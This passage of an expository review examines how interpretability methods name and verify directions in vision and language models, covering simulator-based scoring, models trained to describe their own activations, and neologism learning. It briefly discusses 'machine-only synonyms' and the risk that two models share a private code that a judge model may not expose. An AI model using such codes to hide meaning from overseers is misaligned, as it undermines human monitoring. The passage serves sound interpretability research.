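Akash and colleagues conclude from the fall to 0.507 that language steers the method towards directions the classifier uses. The comparison shows that fixing the strengths in this way helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language. A better control would keep S fixed but compute it from the phrases for an unrelated class, or from random smooth maps. If deletion stayed near 0.9, the meaning of the phrases would have contributed little.

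The insertion and deletion scores also can't show that a name is right. Swapping the labels "green eyes" and "whiskers" after the fitting would change neither the directions nor the scores. The evidence for the names is a set of example heatmaps. In these, "maple neck" falls on the necks of several electric guitars, while FACE's leading factor moves from one part to another. The researchers chose the guitar and axolotl examples by a rule set in advance, which helps, but there are few of them.

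If deletion is scored as it was for FACE, the result on the retinal photographs is close to the maximum, so one direction may again account for nearly all of the prediction. A doctor who sees several named findings beside an image might wrongly assume that each contributed to the diagnosis.

### Scoring a name by its predictions

If a name describes what a direction responds to, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict the direction's value on new images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) uses this idea to score names in vision networks, following earlier work on language models. A second model, the simulator, estimates from the name and a new image the probability that the named concept is present. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the true activations. If the estimates for four images are 1, 0, 1 and 0 and the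 activations are 3, 1, 2 and 0, the correlation is 0.89.

This is stricter than checking a name against the top images, because it covers the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss. Of 50,000 images, the 15 that activated a channel most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on average, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also responded more weakly to dogs, which a method that looks only at the top images would miss.

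They argue that the simulator and the model that produced the name should be different. Otherwise the two could share a misunderstanding, or even a private code, and the name would score well even though people could learn nothing from it. They used two versions of SigLIP, a more recent relative of CLIP, so the two could still share some mistakes. The ranking of the methods held up with a simulator from another model family.

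In a second test, the researchers replaced a channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network's loss was preserved. A score of 1 means perfect preservation, and 0 means no improvement on always using the channel's average. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Source of the description | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, from annotated images | 0.124 | 0.017 |
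| MILAN, from a trained captioning network | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect, from CLIP and a word list | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from data-set labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

The last two rows show results for Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which describes a channel as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. A sum can express more than a single name, so it should do better, but even its replacement score is only 0.073. They list three possible reasons: the channels may have no simple description, the descriptions may be poor, or the simulator may be inaccurate. They suspect that the channels are a large part of the problem. If so, discovered directions may be easier to name, because researchers choose them to be more coherent than channels.

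The test can easily be applied to an SVM. The simulator would predict the SVM's decision values on held-out images from the name alone, and the correlation with its actual values would show how much of the SVM's behaviour the name captures. If an SVM responds to fences and watermarks, either name alone would get a middling score and the two together would get a higher one. The score wouldn't show whether the network uses the concept, because it compares the name only with the direction.

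### Language models describing their own activations

A language model turns each word of its input into a vector before processing it. SelfIE, a method from 2024, inserts an activation vector where a word's vector would normally go and prompts the model to explain it. The model is not trained for this task, and its answers are sensitive to the inserted vector's magnitude.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe directions from sparse autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a direction as a vector and trained it to produce an existing description of the inputs that activate that direction. One of the models was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which should do better than the others if a model has special access to its own activations.

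The researchers checked the descriptions in two ways. For 1,550 directions held out of training, a language model judged how closely the new description matched the existing one. A simulator also predicted activations from the new description, much as in Oikarinen and Weng's test. The researchers also applied the simulator to whole activation vectors, a kind of input not used in training. All scores below are out of 100.

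| Source of the description | Match with existing description | Predicted activations, new directions | Predicted activations, whole vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, features aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Description of the nearest training direction | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
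| SelfIE, best of five vector lengths | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped, as the trained copy beat SelfIE on every measure. It also did much better than borrowing the description of the most similar training direction, so it had learned to do more than look up the closest match. On the simulator's test, it scored slightly higher than the existing descriptions, which scored 43.3.

The model easily beat one outside describer, Qwen3-8B, and on whole vectors it also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But it tied with Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family. Knowledge that only the model itself has can't explain that tie. A simpler explanation is that the model and Llama-3-8B encode information in similar ways, so either can read the other's vectors. Qwen and the 70B model need a learned translation to read the model's vectors, and the quality of that translation matters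 a great deal. Without the initial alignment, the 70B model's score on whole vectors dropped from 33.8 to 12.6.

Li and colleagues report that a describer does better the more its activations resemble those of the model it describes. They interpret this as support for privileged access, in a loose sense, though "access to a familiar format" would be more accurate. The result suggests that a copy of the model is a good choice of describer.

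The simulator isn't a fully independent check either. It and the describers were trained on descriptions from the same public collection, so both may have learned the same habits of wording.

Two further tasks don't depend on how a description is worded. In one, the researchers run the model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace an activation with the one from the same sentence about Rome. The describer has to predict whether the output changes and what it becomes. In the other, it has to predict what happens when they delete part of the input, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. The researchers check the predictions by running the experiment. Li and colleagues report that, on both tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. These tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, because a correct answer concerns what the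 activation does to the output.

### Asking a model to define a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) give a model a new word for a concept and then ask it what the word means. They freeze Gemma-3-4B, add one word to its vocabulary, and train only that word's vector. In each training example, the prompt uses the new word to ask for a kind of answer, and the answer that follows has some property, such as being a single sentence. None of the examples describes the property.

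When the researchers asked the model for synonyms or a definition of a new word, its answers were often sensible. For a word trained on very long answers, the synonyms included "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy". To check the answers, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with the model's own description and measured whether the same behaviour appeared. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples that the description closed.

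| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new word on average, but they failed for the frequent use of "like", a stylistic habit that the model apparently couldn't describe. Single synonyms were much weaker.

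This check shows that a description has the right effect on the model, which is a kind of faithfulness, but people may not understand the description in the same way. One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to the training examples. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These synonyms are an example of the private code that Oikarinen and Weng warn about, and because "lack" also worked on Gemini, using a different model as the judge won't always expose such a code.

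A wrong description can also pass if following it produces the measured behavior. The model described the word trained on incorrect answers as meaning a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with sentences cut short. Incorrect answers can be fluent, but a model told to be incoherent will give many wrong answers, so this description could close the gap in wrongness without identifying the property. Measuring several properties, such as fluency and correctness, would reveal the difference.

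The researchers chose these properties themselves, so the experiments don't involve unsupervised discovery. Someone could apply the method to a discovered direction by adding it to a language model's activations, collecting the altered answers, training a new word on them and asking the model what the word means. They could then compare the model's self-description with an outside model's description of what the same answers have in common. For single-sentence answers, an outside model would almost certainly succeed. A self-description would be more useful if the outside model missed the property and the self-description predicted the model's behaviour on new questions.
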